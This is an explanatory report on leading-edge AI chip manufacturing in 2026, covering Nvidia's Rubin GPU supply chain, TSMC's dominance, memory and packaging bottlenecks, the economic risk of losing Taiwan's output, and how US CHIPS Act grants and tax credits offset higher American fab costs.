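# Domestic Chip Manufacturing, GPU Supply and the Enforcement of AI Safeguards

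## How is a leading-edge AI chip made, and who controls each step?

An AI chip is a data-centre processor for training or running AI models. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which was first made to draw video-game images but also suits the arithmetic of neural networks. A handful of factories, most of them in Taiwan, make the best AI chips. The United States, China, Japan and the European Union are all spending public money to move production within their own borders, which is called onshoring.

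Chips may also give governments leverage over AI. Developers need enormous amounts of compute, the computing power that trains and runs models, usually measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips of a stated type. A government that decides who gets the chips may be able to demand safeguards in return, such as testing, protection of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), limits on users, or a halt to training. How much domestic factories would add to that leverage depends on which production steps a country has, and those steps are spread across many places.

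This section follows Nvidia's Rubin GPU because it is the company's newest in volume production. Nvidia announced on 17 November 2026 that the Vera Rubin NVL72, a server rack with 72 of these GPUs, had shipped. Each GPU has two dies (rectangular pieces of circuitry cut from a silicon wafer), 336 billion transistors and 288 GB of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*.

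### Design

Nvidia designs its GPUs but owns no fabs, the factories that build circuits on blank wafers. Its engineers write the chip's logic as code. Design software then converts the code into a map of transistors and wires, simulates it, and checks it against the manufacturer's rules. Three companies sell most of this software: Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, the largely US-based arm of a German group.

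Those rules tie a design to its manufacturer. Each manufacturer has its own set for every process node, or generation of manufacturing technology, such as N4, N3 or N2. (N3 is also called "3 nm", though these names no longer match the size of any physical feature.) A layout for one company's 3 nm node will not work on another's, so a chip designer that switches manufacturers has to redo much of the physical design and pay for new masks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern.

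Nvidia's rivals include AMD, which sells GPUs, and Google and Amazon, which order chips of their own design. But Nvidia earned $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue in the quarter to 25 October 2026, up 110% on a year earlier. All four companies are American, and the US position is stronger in design than in any other step.

### Wafers and EUV lithography

The finished layout goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other companies to sell. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes Rubin on a 3 nm process.

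In the fab, a 300-millimetre wafer goes through roughly a thousand steps over three months or more. Machines lay down a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto it and etch away the unwanted material, repeating the cycle for dozens of layers. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. To produce the EUV light, a laser hits droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second, turning them into a hot plasma that emits light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors.

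Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells EUV machines. It relies on mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German companies, and on light-source work at its subsidiary in California. Most of the other critical machines in a fab come from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. So even a Taiwanese-owned fab in Taiwan depends on equipment that three or four other governments could withhold.

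Current EUV machines print one rectangle at a time, at most 26 by 33 millimetres. This maximum, called the reticle limit, caps the size of a single die. Both dies in Nvidia's Rubin GPU reach it, according to WhatPSU's *NVIDIA Unveils Next-Generation "Rubin" GPU*. To make a bigger processor, Nvidia has to join dies together.

TSMC's share of the world's foundry revenue hit a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). South Korea's Samsung was second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4%, according to the same data (蘇, *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, 2026).

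These shares probably understate TSMC's lead in AI chips because they cover all foundry work, including old nodes that make cheap power-control chips. "Leading-edge" means the newest nodes in volume production, or nodes close to them. Only Samsung and Intel have anything comparable to TSMC's production at those nodes. SMIC has to work without EUV machines. TSMC earns most of its wafer revenue from the newer nodes. In the third quarter of 2026, 3 nm brought in 33%, 5 nm 28% and the new 2 nm node 8%, according to the October earnings call transcript in 张, *台积电法说会*.

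### Memory

A processor as fast as Rubin would sit idle much of the time if its data came from ordinary memory modules. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) solves this by stacking dies of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, right beside the processor, with thousands of vertical connections running through the stack. Each Rubin GPU uses eight stacks of the newest type, HBM4, so a 72-GPU rack needs 576 stacks.

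Three companies make HBM in volume: SK hynix and Samsung, which are South Korean, and Micron, which is American. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding), according to Counterpoint Research figures reported in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026).

Samsung may already have overtaken SK hynix as the largest seller of HBM by revenue. The investment bank Bernstein estimated that Samsung's HBM revenue in the third quarter was $8.7 billion, compared with $7.6 billion for SK hynix (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). These figures are rough because Bernstein derived them from regional export statistics.

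### Packaging, testing and assembly

Advanced packaging joins several dies and memory stacks into one chip. TSMC's main method for AI chips is CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". Machines set the GPU dies and HBM stacks side by side on a thin layer with very fine wiring, then mount that layer on a substrate, a small stiff board that spreads the connections far enough apart to attach to a server board. Rubin uses a variant, CoWoS-L, in which small pieces of silicon carry the densest connections.

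Intel, Taiwan's ASE and the American company Amkor also do advanced packaging. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said on the October call that TSMC was mass-producing packages five times the reticle limit and that he thought no other company could yet do so. Wei has an interest in saying this, but large packages do seem to be hard to make. Schilling reports in *Probleme beim Packaging* that packaging problems led Nvidia to drop a version of its next GPU, Rubin Ultra, with four compute dies. Dies made in a fab abroad also need packaging. James (2026) reports in *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* that in July 2026 the dies TSMC made in Arizona for Blackwell, the generation before Rubin, still went to Taiwan for this step.

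Probes test every die while it is still on the wafer, because one bad die can ruin a package full of good parts. Manufacturers test the chip again after packaging and once more in the finished server. Advantest of Japan and Teradyne of the United States make most of the test machines.

Server makers then mount the GPUs on boards with CPUs and networking chips, add liquid cooling and wire up the rack. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron do most of this, often in plants outside Taiwan. Lee (2026), in *Vera Rubin transition gap eases as ASIC, general servers rescue supply chain*, reported in August that Taiwan's server makers were bridging a gap in orders before volume production of Vera Rubin. The largest cloud companies put Vera Rubin into production use at their sites in about a month, half the time the previous system took, according to Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned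 from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*.

### Why a new supplier takes years

Money buys a building and, after a wait, machines. It does not buy yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work. A standard approximation is

Y = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. A wafer holds about 60 dies of Rubin's size, each around 8 cm². The defect rates below are illustrative, but they show what a big die does to a manufacturer that is still learning.

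| Fatal defects per cm² | Yield, 1 cm² phone chip | Yield, 8 cm² GPU die | Good GPU dies out of 60 | Two-die GPUs per wafer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 (mature line) | 95% | 67% | 40 | 20 |
| 0.20 (new line) | 82% | 20% | 12 | 6 |

The new line could profitably make phone chips. For GPUs, it would produce less than a third of the mature line's output with the same machines and wafers. Real GPU yields are higher than the formula's estimates because designers add spare blocks and switch off faulty ones, but the gap between the two lines remains.

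Packaging adds its own losses. A Rubin package requires ten placements, two for dies and eight for memory stacks. If each succeeds 99% of the time, about one package in ten fails, and each failure wastes many expensive working parts.

Lowering D depends mostly on experience, such as knowing which settings on one machine upset the results of another forty steps later, or what a certain pattern of failures across the wafer means. Little of this is in a manual. In the summer of 2026, SK hynix told investors that its lead in yield, quality and customer trust "cannot be replicated in a short period of time", as Jie reports. This was a bold claim, because Samsung's share of HBM revenue had just jumped from 21% to 33% in a single quarter. But Samsung has made DRAM for decades, so its recovery shows how fast an established maker can catch up and is little evidence of how a company starting from nothing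 would do.

Tesla and SpaceX have the money and the will to build Terafab, a chip factory, and TSMC is in talks about working with them. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, requires TSMC to operate any factory it takes part in.

Equipment determines how quickly even the leading chipmaker can expand. In October 2026, TSMC announced another 3 nm fab in Tainan, where it already has a large site, and said it expects volume production in the first half of 2028. The most experienced company in the business therefore expects to need 15 to 20 months to repeat a process it already runs. A new node takes longer. TSMC began volume production of 2 nm chips at the end of 2025, and three quarters later the start-up costs were still reducing its profit margin.

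The next step is qualification, in which a customer tests samples from a particular production line, often for months, before buying in volume. If the samples fail, the supplier has to fix the fault. TrendForce said in June 2026 that even SK hynix, then the market leader, had run into trouble with data signals in its HBM4. Customer approval slipped, full production moved to the third quarter, and SK hynix switched some of the capacity to ordinary DRAM, according to 권. A newcomer would face the same tests without a track record or another business that could use the idle capacity.

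### What limited supply in 2026

The evidence of a shortage is strongest for wafers. TrendForce found that AI chips kept TSMC's 5/4 nm and 3 nm lines full in the second quarter. In October, TSMC said that demand exceeded supply even after allowing for customers' finances and access to power, and that chipmaking equipment was still short (박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*).

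Companies say such things to nervous investors, and Asian chip shares were falling that day, but TSMC's spending is stronger evidence of a shortage. It normally stops adding capacity to a node once it reaches its target, yet it is now building more 3 nm fabs in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan and converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm work. It also kept its 2026 investment budget at $60–64 billion. It is less clear how long the shortage will last. 박 reports that TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027, while 郑 reports that Wei could not say whether the gap will widen or narrow.

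Memory was scarce too. SK hynix made an operating margin of 80% in the third quarter and had long-term agreements with 14 major customers (Hsiao, 2026, *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*). Cloud companies finished negotiating multi-year supply deals and then ordered still more server memory. TrendForce expected contract prices for DRAM, including HBM, to rise another 15–20% in the fourth quarter (박, 2026, *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*). The three companies that make HBM also took 87% of all DRAM revenue in the third quarter, so a buyer who cannot get enough from them has almost nowhere else to buy it.

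The shortage has affected Nvidia's own designs. Telecompaper's *Nvidia adjusts Vera CPU design to address memory supply shortfalls* cites TrendForce as saying that Nvidia reduced the low-power DRAM serving the CPU on its Vera Rubin modules because suppliers' preliminary allocations for 2027 would not cover the original amount. The separate HBM in the 72-GPU rack stayed at 20.7 TB, but Nvidia lowered its official speed from 22 to 19.2 TB per second for each GPU, according to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*. HBM4 was therefore slower than Nvidia had planned, and it was also arriving late from one of its main makers.

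Packaging was the bottleneck in 2023 and 2024, but the evidence for 2026 is less direct. Nvidia is paying billions of dollars to expand suppliers' capacity in substrates, packaging, testing and optical parts through 2028, according to Uko (2026), in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*. It would not do this if the parts were easy to get, but the spending looks more like a way to secure supply for 2027 and 2028 than proof that packaging held back Rubin. Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of volume deliveries, according to 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of Nvidia's November earnings call. The same account puts Nvidia's purchase commitments at $390 billion, more than three times its quarterly revenue, so a good part of the industry's future capacity is already committed to Nvidia.

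Power seems to have affected which customers got chips more than how many chips were available. TSMC sent its own staff to check construction and electricity supply at American data centres, and said that the large cloud companies were well prepared. Nvidia gives priority to customers whose sites and funding are ready, and concentrates its financing for customers on land, power and buildings, which suggests that these are hard to get. But if power had been the tighter limit overall, GPUs would have piled up in warehouses, and the rent for those already running would have been a poor measure of chip supply. Nvidia reported instead that it could not meet demand, that its GPUs at cloud companies were in full use, and that some customers were renewing contracts for Hopper GPUs, two generations old, at up to twice the original price.

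## Why do governments treat chip factories as strategic for AI?

Governments that want chip factories at home usually give four reasons for treating chips as a security problem, unlike many other scarce imports: AI capability depends on compute; a blockade, war or earthquake could cut off supplies from Taiwan; in a shortage, chips go to whoever has first claim on them; and armed forces and intelligence agencies want a source they can trust. The danger to Taiwan is by far the strongest reason, and the others depend on it more than they seem to.

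### Compute, and who makes it

Compute is the main physical input to AI, according to *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's AI chips. Epoch AI counts these chips in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a GPU from 2022. OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

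But more compute does not produce a proportionate lead. Chinese developers have far fewer good chips, yet most observers put them only months behind the American leaders, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. Some of their progress may come from distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers.

The United States also bought its compute. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Taiwan did nearly all the leading-edge chip manufacturing. The need for compute therefore gives a country a reason to have its own factories only if it might one day be unable to buy the chips it needs.

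### What losing Taiwan would cost

Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimated that a US–China war over Taiwan would cost about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of world GDP, and that a year-long blockade would cost 5.3%. In both cases, it assumed that losing Taiwan would remove 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips and 31% of the less advanced ones, and that industries using chips would cut their output in proportion. For the war, it also assumed a complete halt to US–China trade, a Chinese ban on chip exports, disrupted ports and a large financial shock. More fabs in Arizona would do little about most of these added disruptions, so the blockade figure is the better guide to the cost of losing the chips themselves.

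*The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict*, a report by the research firm Rhodium Group that draws on work from 2022, estimates the disruption from a blockade at "well over two trillion dollars". The estimate assumes that all of Taiwan's trade stops, with no sanctions and no fighting. Most of the total is $1.6 trillion a year in lost revenue at companies that use Taiwanese chips, which Rhodium calculated from the share of chips each industry buys from TSMC. The two studies' figures are not directly comparable because revenue at risk is not the same as lost GDP.

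The Institute for Economics & Peace estimates on its site Vision of Humanity that a blockade would cut world output by 2.8% in the first year, about half of Bloomberg's estimate. Mickle reports in *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored* that consultants, in a confidential 2022 report for the Semiconductor Industry Association, expected a cut in Taiwanese supply to reduce US output by 11% and China's by 16%. Bloomberg's war scenario puts those losses at 6.6% and 11%. The estimates differ by a factor of about two, but all of them amount to a very bad recession.

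Bloomberg gives both a war and a total blockade a low probability. It considers a further rise in tension most likely, and estimates that this would cost 0.2% of world GDP in the first year. But even a low probability of a blockade can justify a lot of spending, because Bloomberg estimates that one would cost the United States 3.2% of GDP, or roughly $1 trillion. If the chance were 1% a year (an illustrative figure), the expected loss would be about $10 billion a year. Domestic fabs would avert only part of that loss, which supports subsidies in the billions but not an unlimited budget.

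Companies have been slow to buy American-made chips as insurance against losing supply from Taiwan. In July 2023 the heads of the CIA and of US national intelligence briefed the chief executives of Apple, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm on China's plans. The companies placed no significant new orders for American chips afterwards, Mickle reports. Chips from US fabs cost over 25% more, so a company that bought them would have been at a disadvantage in every year without a disruption. If Taiwan's supply were cut off, a company that hadn't paid extra would be in the same trouble as its competitors. This weak incentive for companies to pay is probably the best economic argument for government involvement.

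An earthquake is more likely to cause a stoppage, but the stoppage would probably be much smaller. After the magnitude 7.2 earthquake of April 2024, Taiwan's strongest in 25 years, TSMC had more than 70% of its tools working again within ten hours. Its fabs are also spread over several cities.

War in Iran tested Taiwan's energy supply in 2026 by closing the Strait of Hormuz, the route for about 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas. Gas prices in Asia rose by around 70%, and Taiwan gets 30–40% of its electricity from gas. Epoch AI predicted in April that the fabs would keep running, because electricity cost TSMC less than 3% of its 2024 revenue and it could outbid almost anyone for power. TSMC's record market share in the second quarter fits that prediction. In July, Taiwan's economics ministry dismissed a warning from Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, that an energy disruption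 there could devastate the world economy (Focus Taiwan, *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning*, 2026). The evidence supports the ministry on price shocks, but a blockade would stop the gas tankers themselves, and TSMC could not solve that by paying more.

### Six months without new chips

A phone factory uses up chips every day, and Bloomberg expects chip inventories to run out within weeks of a blockade. AI developers are less vulnerable because they use the same chips for years.

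If Taiwan's output stopped for six months, installed compute would keep growing for three months as chips already sold came online, and then stay flat. This is based on Epoch AI's reference case, in which chips start operating one quarter after they are sold. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that the world's stock tripled that year. If the stock kept tripling every year without a stop, it would grow by a factor of 3^(t/12) in t months.

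| Months after the stop begins | Installed compute, no stop | Installed compute, with stop | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| 3 | 132 | 132 | 0% |
| 6 | 173 | 132 | 24% |
| 9 | 228 | 132 | 42% |
| 12 | 300 | 132 | 56% |

If the fabs restarted at full speed with their half-finished wafers intact, new chips would start coming online around month nine. If the stop ruined those wafers, replacing them would take at least three more months, and the shortfall would reach the last row of the table. The table leaves out the small output from elsewhere and the chips that fail in use, which owners could not replace.

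Epoch AI points out that companies can research and train new models with a fixed amount of compute, so training would continue if the supply of new chips stopped. But companies would have to divide their compute between training, experiments and paying customers. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A company growing that fast without more chips would soon have to raise prices, turn customers away or take chips from its researchers.

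The biggest developers could also take over compute that others now use. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI has been doubling its compute every six months. If the world's stock stopped growing, the two companies would need 30–40% of it between them to double their compute once. That is a lot to rent in half a year, but Anthropic has already agreed to rent an entire data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI.

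OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so other customers could outbid them for it in a shortage. Google and Meta are less exposed because they own most of theirs. A six-month stop in chip supply would probably set the leading labs back by months, favour those that own their chips, and hurt start-ups and universities most.

The effect on the balance between the United States and China is harder to predict. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an openly speculative forum post, suggests that the United States might keep much of its advantage because it has the larger stock of chips and China also depends on Taiwan for them. That dependence may be shrinking. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Chinese regulators are considering barring companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from using foreign foundries for advanced chips.

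### First claim on scarce chips

During the 2026 shortage, customers got chips based on their money and early orders, not on where the chips were made. Nvidia gave priority to customers with finished sites and secure funding, most of them American companies buying from Taiwan. Epoch AI blames OpenAI and Anthropic for much of the tight supply and for a rise of about 30% in GPU rental prices by May.

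In a crisis, the US government could use the Defense Production Act to put its own orders ahead of other customers' at American factories, and other governments could do something similar. In Bloomberg's war scenario, China limits the loss of output in its chip-using industries to 30% by keeping its own chips at home, while the same industries elsewhere lose 65–75%. These figures depend on the economists' assumptions, and the chips China would keep are mostly older types. Priority at a domestic factory also helps less if a later production step happens abroad. In July, dies made in Arizona still went to Taiwan for packaging.

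### Military users and the Section 232 finding

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the US president restrict imports that the Commerce Department finds to threaten national security. On 22 December 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reported that imports of semiconductors, chipmaking equipment and products made from them pose such a threat. President Trump summarised the report in Proclamation 11002 of 14 January 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). According to the proclamation, the United States uses about a quarter of the world's semiconductors but fully makes only about 10% of the chips it needs.

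Lutnick found this capacity too small for projected defence needs as well as for commercial demand. Radar, electronic warfare, and missile and drone guidance need high-performance chips, and some military chips must also survive extreme environments. On AI, he found that importing data-centre chips threatens security unless the imports help build up the American supply chain. A 25% tariff on certain advanced chips followed.

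The 10% figure covers every kind of chip, including those in washing machines, so it is weak evidence about AI. It also counts only chips made "fully" in the country, which would presumably exclude a die made in Arizona and packaged in Taiwan. The law requires the secretary to count economic welfare as part of national security, so the secretary can find a threat even if the armed forces face no shortage.

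Military and intelligence users worry about tampering as well as supply, but the proclamation deals only with supply. Defence is a small part of chip demand, and much of what it needs is made on older nodes, so a few secure production lines could cover most of it at far less cost than a leading-edge industry. AI complicates this because agencies that want to run large models need the same GPUs as everyone else. For those GPUs, the military argument is mostly the same as the Taiwan argument. The proclamation does not mention another possible motive, using chips to enforce AI safeguards.

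### Taiwan's position and the silicon shield

Taiwan's government wants to share production while keeping its lead. President William Lai told a trade show in September that Taiwan would work with other countries to spread risk and would remain a reliable supplier, according to the Taipei Times' *Taiwan's chip prowess built on democracy, Lai says* (2026). His government says Trump's charge that Taiwan "stole" the American chip business is unfair, though it has backed Taiwanese investment in the United States. Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, told the same show by video that "concentration without resilience is a vulnerability".

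In July, TSMC added $100 billion to its American plans, for a total of $265 billion. Taiwan's cabinet said it respected companies' expansion abroad and supported more fabs at home (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan backs TSMC's US expansion while reaffirming advanced chip leadership at home*). It also promised to work to keep TSMC's most advanced technology in Taiwan (Focus Taiwan, 2026, *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan*). Mickle describes an unofficial rule that TSMC must introduce its newest technology on the island first.

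Part of the reason is the "silicon shield", the idea that China will hesitate to attack factories its own economy needs, and that other countries will help defend factories they need. Hsu (2022), a former Taiwanese legislator, warned that TSMC can move only so much production abroad before Taiwan loses this protection. Ketagalan Media's *From King Cotton to Managed Diffusion* (2026) describes a trap in which other countries work harder to reduce their dependence on Taiwan as it becomes more indispensable. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* argues that investment abroad could instead strengthen the shield, because joint work on AI chips ties American interests more closely to Taiwan's.

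The shield probably does less to deter China than its name implies. As the Council on Foreign Relations notes, Beijing wanted Taiwan long before large language models existed. It would still want the island without the fabs. When chip executives doubted that Xi Jinping would accept the economic damage of invading, Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, pointed to Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

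Onshoring could matter through its effect on American support for Taiwan, but so far little production has moved. Pollard and Brown (2026), in *Taiwan Strikes Deal to Restore Chip Manufacturing to Arizona*, put TSMC's Arizona fab at about 2.3% of the world's projected advanced wafer output for 2026, which leaves the United States almost as dependent as before. Lutnick wants 40% of Taiwan's chip manufacturing in the United States, and if he came close to that goal, Hsu's worry would be serious. Talk of moving the industry may do harm sooner than the factories themselves. A Stimson Center commentary, which does not oppose some onshoring, argues that American threats to take the industry unsettle people in Taiwan and help pro-Beijing narratives.

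### Allies, jobs and votes

If the problem is concentration in Taiwan, factories in any friendly country would help. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) recommends that Europe diversify by working with Taiwan, and cites the €10 billion fab that TSMC and three European companies are building in Dresden. It also warns that alternative supply will take decades. Building only at home looks no quicker. The United States is on track to spend $200 billion on chip plants through 2030 and would still have only about 10% of world production, according to industry figures that Mickle cites.

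Spreading production among allies would work well against an earthquake or a blockade of Taiwan alone. It would work less well in a regional war, because Japan and South Korea, the allies with the most relevant skills, are close to where the fighting would be. In Bloomberg's war scenario, Japan's economy shrinks by 14.7% and South Korea's by 23%. This is a reason to have some leading-edge capacity in America or Europe, which is roughly what Pollard and Brown mean when they call the argument for onshoring "narrow and prudent".

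Jobs and votes may explain more of the policy than AI does. President Biden signed the CHIPS Act, with about $50 billion for the industry, in August 2022, three months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. *Biden-Harris Administration Announces CHIPS Incentives Award with TSMC Arizona*, the U.S. Department of Commerce's 2024 announcement of a grant of up to $6.6 billion, has "Over 20,000 Jobs" in its subheading. Those are construction jobs, and the department expected only about 6,000 permanent manufacturing jobs, or up to $1.1 million of grant money for each. That would be a poor bargain if jobs were the only aim, but a politician can announce 20,000 jobs before an election, while voters may never notice that a new factory prevented a shortage during a blockade. AI better explains the later urgency about the newest nodes than the original decision to subsidize the industry.

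## How do subsidies, tax credits and government shareholdings bring factories home?

A company that could build a fab in Taiwan will build it in the United States only if something makes up for the higher cost. Published estimates of that extra cost vary from under 10% to 400%, mostly because they measure different things.

### The cost gap

TSMC says that building a fab in the United States costs up to five times as much as in Taiwan, according to Digital Citizen's *TSMC Says US Chip Fabs Cost Up to Five Times More*. *The Chip Insider*, from the research firm TechInsights, uses a machine-by-machine model of fab costs to estimate that processing a wafer costs TSMC less than 10% more in Arizona than in Taiwan.

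Both figures can be roughly right. Most of the cost of a leading-edge fab is machines, and suppliers such as ASML and Applied Materials charge the same for them in Taiwan and the United States, as Tom's Hardware explains in *Producing wafers at TSMC Arizona is only 10% more expensive*. American wages are about three times Taiwanese ones, but fabs are so automated that labour makes up less than 2% of the total cost.

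Suppose, for illustration, that a Taiwanese fab needs $16 billion of machines, which TSMC writes off over five years, and a $4 billion building, which it writes off over twenty. Depreciation is then $3.4 billion a year. If the building costs five times as much in Arizona and the machines cost the same, depreciation rises to $4.2 billion, or 24% more. If depreciation is half the cost of a Taiwanese wafer and all other costs are the same in both places, the American wafer costs 12% more.

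That result assumes a full fab. Machines lose value whether or not they are running, so a fab at half volume has twice the depreciation per wafer. At that volume, the American wafer in the example would cost 74% more than the Taiwanese one. Wccftech's *TSMC US Expansion Crushes Chip Margins* puts depreciation per wafer about four times higher in the United States and gives low volume as a main reason.

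TSMC's own forecasts also point to a large gap in the early years. Digital Citizen reports that TSMC expects its overseas fabs to lower its profit margin by 2–3 percentage points at first and 3–4 points later. If those fabs brought in a tenth of TSMC's revenue (again an illustrative figure), a loss of 2.5 points would mean they cost 25 cents more per dollar of sales than the fabs in Taiwan. A 10% rise in wafer costs would account for only a few cents of that difference.

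TSMC has reasons to stress the expense of making chips in the U.S., since a high figure helps it negotiate prices with customers and subsidies with governments. Wei, its chief executive, said in April 2024 that customers who want chips from a particular place must share the extra cost, according to Xataka On's *TSMC Has Always Claimed Making Chips in the U.S. Is More Expensive*. The extra cost of U.S. production is probably around 10% for a mature fab running at full capacity and several times that while a new fab is filling up.

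### Grants and loans under the CHIPS Act

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for manufacturing incentives, mostly grants, and let the Commerce Department lend up to $75 billion. Companies competed for this money, and by April 2024 the department had received more than 630 statements of interest, according to NIST, the federal standards agency that houses the programme. After reviewing a full application, officials could offer a company non-binding preliminary terms. They then checked the company's finances and plans and negotiated a final contract.

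TSMC Arizona signed preliminary terms in April 2024 and received its final award that November. The award included up to $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans. The grants would cover about a tenth of the more than $65 billion that TSMC then planned to invest in three fabs. TSMC has to repay the loans, so it gains only from their lower interest rate. If that rate were, for illustration, two percentage points below a bank's, borrowing $5 billion would save TSMC $100 million a year.

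The government pays the $6.6 billion in stages, as TSMC reaches milestones in construction, production and sales, so if TSMC built the shell of a fab and then stopped, the government would keep the rest. The first fab was to start production in the first half of 2025, the second in 2028 and the third by the end of the decade, according to NIST's *TSMC Arizona*.

The plan changed while the two sides were negotiating. In April, TSMC said the second fab would make 2 nm chips as well as 3 nm ones. The final award lists only 3 nm chips for the second fab, with 2 nm chips and a more advanced version called A16 listed for the third.

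A company that accepts a grant also agrees not to significantly expand advanced chip production in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea for ten years. The Commerce Department set the limit at 5% of a plant's capacity, with looser rules for older kinds of chip. It can reclaim the whole grant if the company breaks the rules. TSMC also agreed not to buy back its own shares for five years, with some exceptions. None of these conditions cover what TSMC's customers do with the chips.

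### The investment tax credit

The CHIPS Act also created a tax credit, Section 48D, which is probably worth more to chipmakers than the grants. It returns a fixed share of what a company invests in an American plant that makes chips or chipmaking equipment. Companies do not compete for it, and the law sets no cap on the total. A company claims the credit when the building or machine enters service, and can take it as a cash payment if it owes too little tax to use the full credit.

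The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 raised the tax credit's rate from 25% to 35% for property that enters service after 31 December 2025, according to Thomson Reuters' *Bipartisan Push for Semiconductor Credit Extension Expansion*. On $20 billion of eligible spending, this increases the credit from $5 billion to $7 billion.

TSMC told the government in 2024 that it planned to claim the credit on top of its grant. If all $65 billion qualified, the credit at 25% would be $16 billion, about two and a half times the grant. Much of the spending on the second and third fabs should now earn 35%. *US Semiconductor Manufacturing Tax Credits Must Be Extended and Broadened* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, calls the credit "even more important" than the $39 billion.

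The example from the cost comparison gives an idea of whether these rates are about right. The table shows the cost of an American wafer if the same wafer costs 100 in Taiwan and the credit applies to all the machines and buildings.

| American fab | No credit | 25% credit | 35% credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 112 | 96 | 90 |
| Half full | 174 | 143 | 130 |

Even the old rate more than closes the gap when a fab is full, but neither rate closes it when the fab is half full. The table ignores grants, financing costs and Taiwan's own tax breaks, so the exact numbers don't matter much. But if TechInsights is right about mature fabs, the case for 35% has to rest on the expensive early years, or on some benefit to the country beyond matching Taiwan's costs.

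The increase also went partly to projects that didn't need it, because it applies to plants that were already under construction in 2025, whose owners had decided to build them at 25%. Congress did not extend the credit's deadline, so a project whose construction begins after 31 December 2026 gets nothing (Senate Finance Committee, *Crapo, Wyden Reaffirm Commitment to Extending Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit*). Companies therefore had less than 18 months to respond to the higher rate by choosing a site, getting permits and starting work.

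Former Intel chief Gelsinger argued in November that a tax credit companies can count on for a long time attracts more new investment than a brief increase in the rate, because fabs take years to plan (박지은, 2026, *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진*).

As of early December 2026, Congress had not extended the deadline. Senators John Cornyn, a Republican from Texas, and Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, introduced a bill (S.5809) on 19 November to extend it by five years. Samsung has its main American plants in Texas, and TSMC has its main ones in Arizona. The leaders of both parties on the Senate Finance Committee had promised in August to work for an extension. Gelsinger wants the credit to last until 2032, a year longer than the bill proposes.

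Little time is left to pass a separate bill, but the measure could become part of a larger one. On 3 December, Senate leaders were preparing a year-end package to keep the government open past 11 December, with the annual defence bill and possibly a farm bill attached (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*).

The deadline is also easier to meet than it looks. According to the tax firm Instead (2026), a company can meet it by starting physical work or by using a "safe harbour" that requires spending 5% of the cost, which is $1 billion for a $20 billion fab. A company with a site and enough cash can therefore secure the credit this month for a plant that will take years to build, as long as the work continues. Companies still looking for a site or for money are the most likely to miss out.

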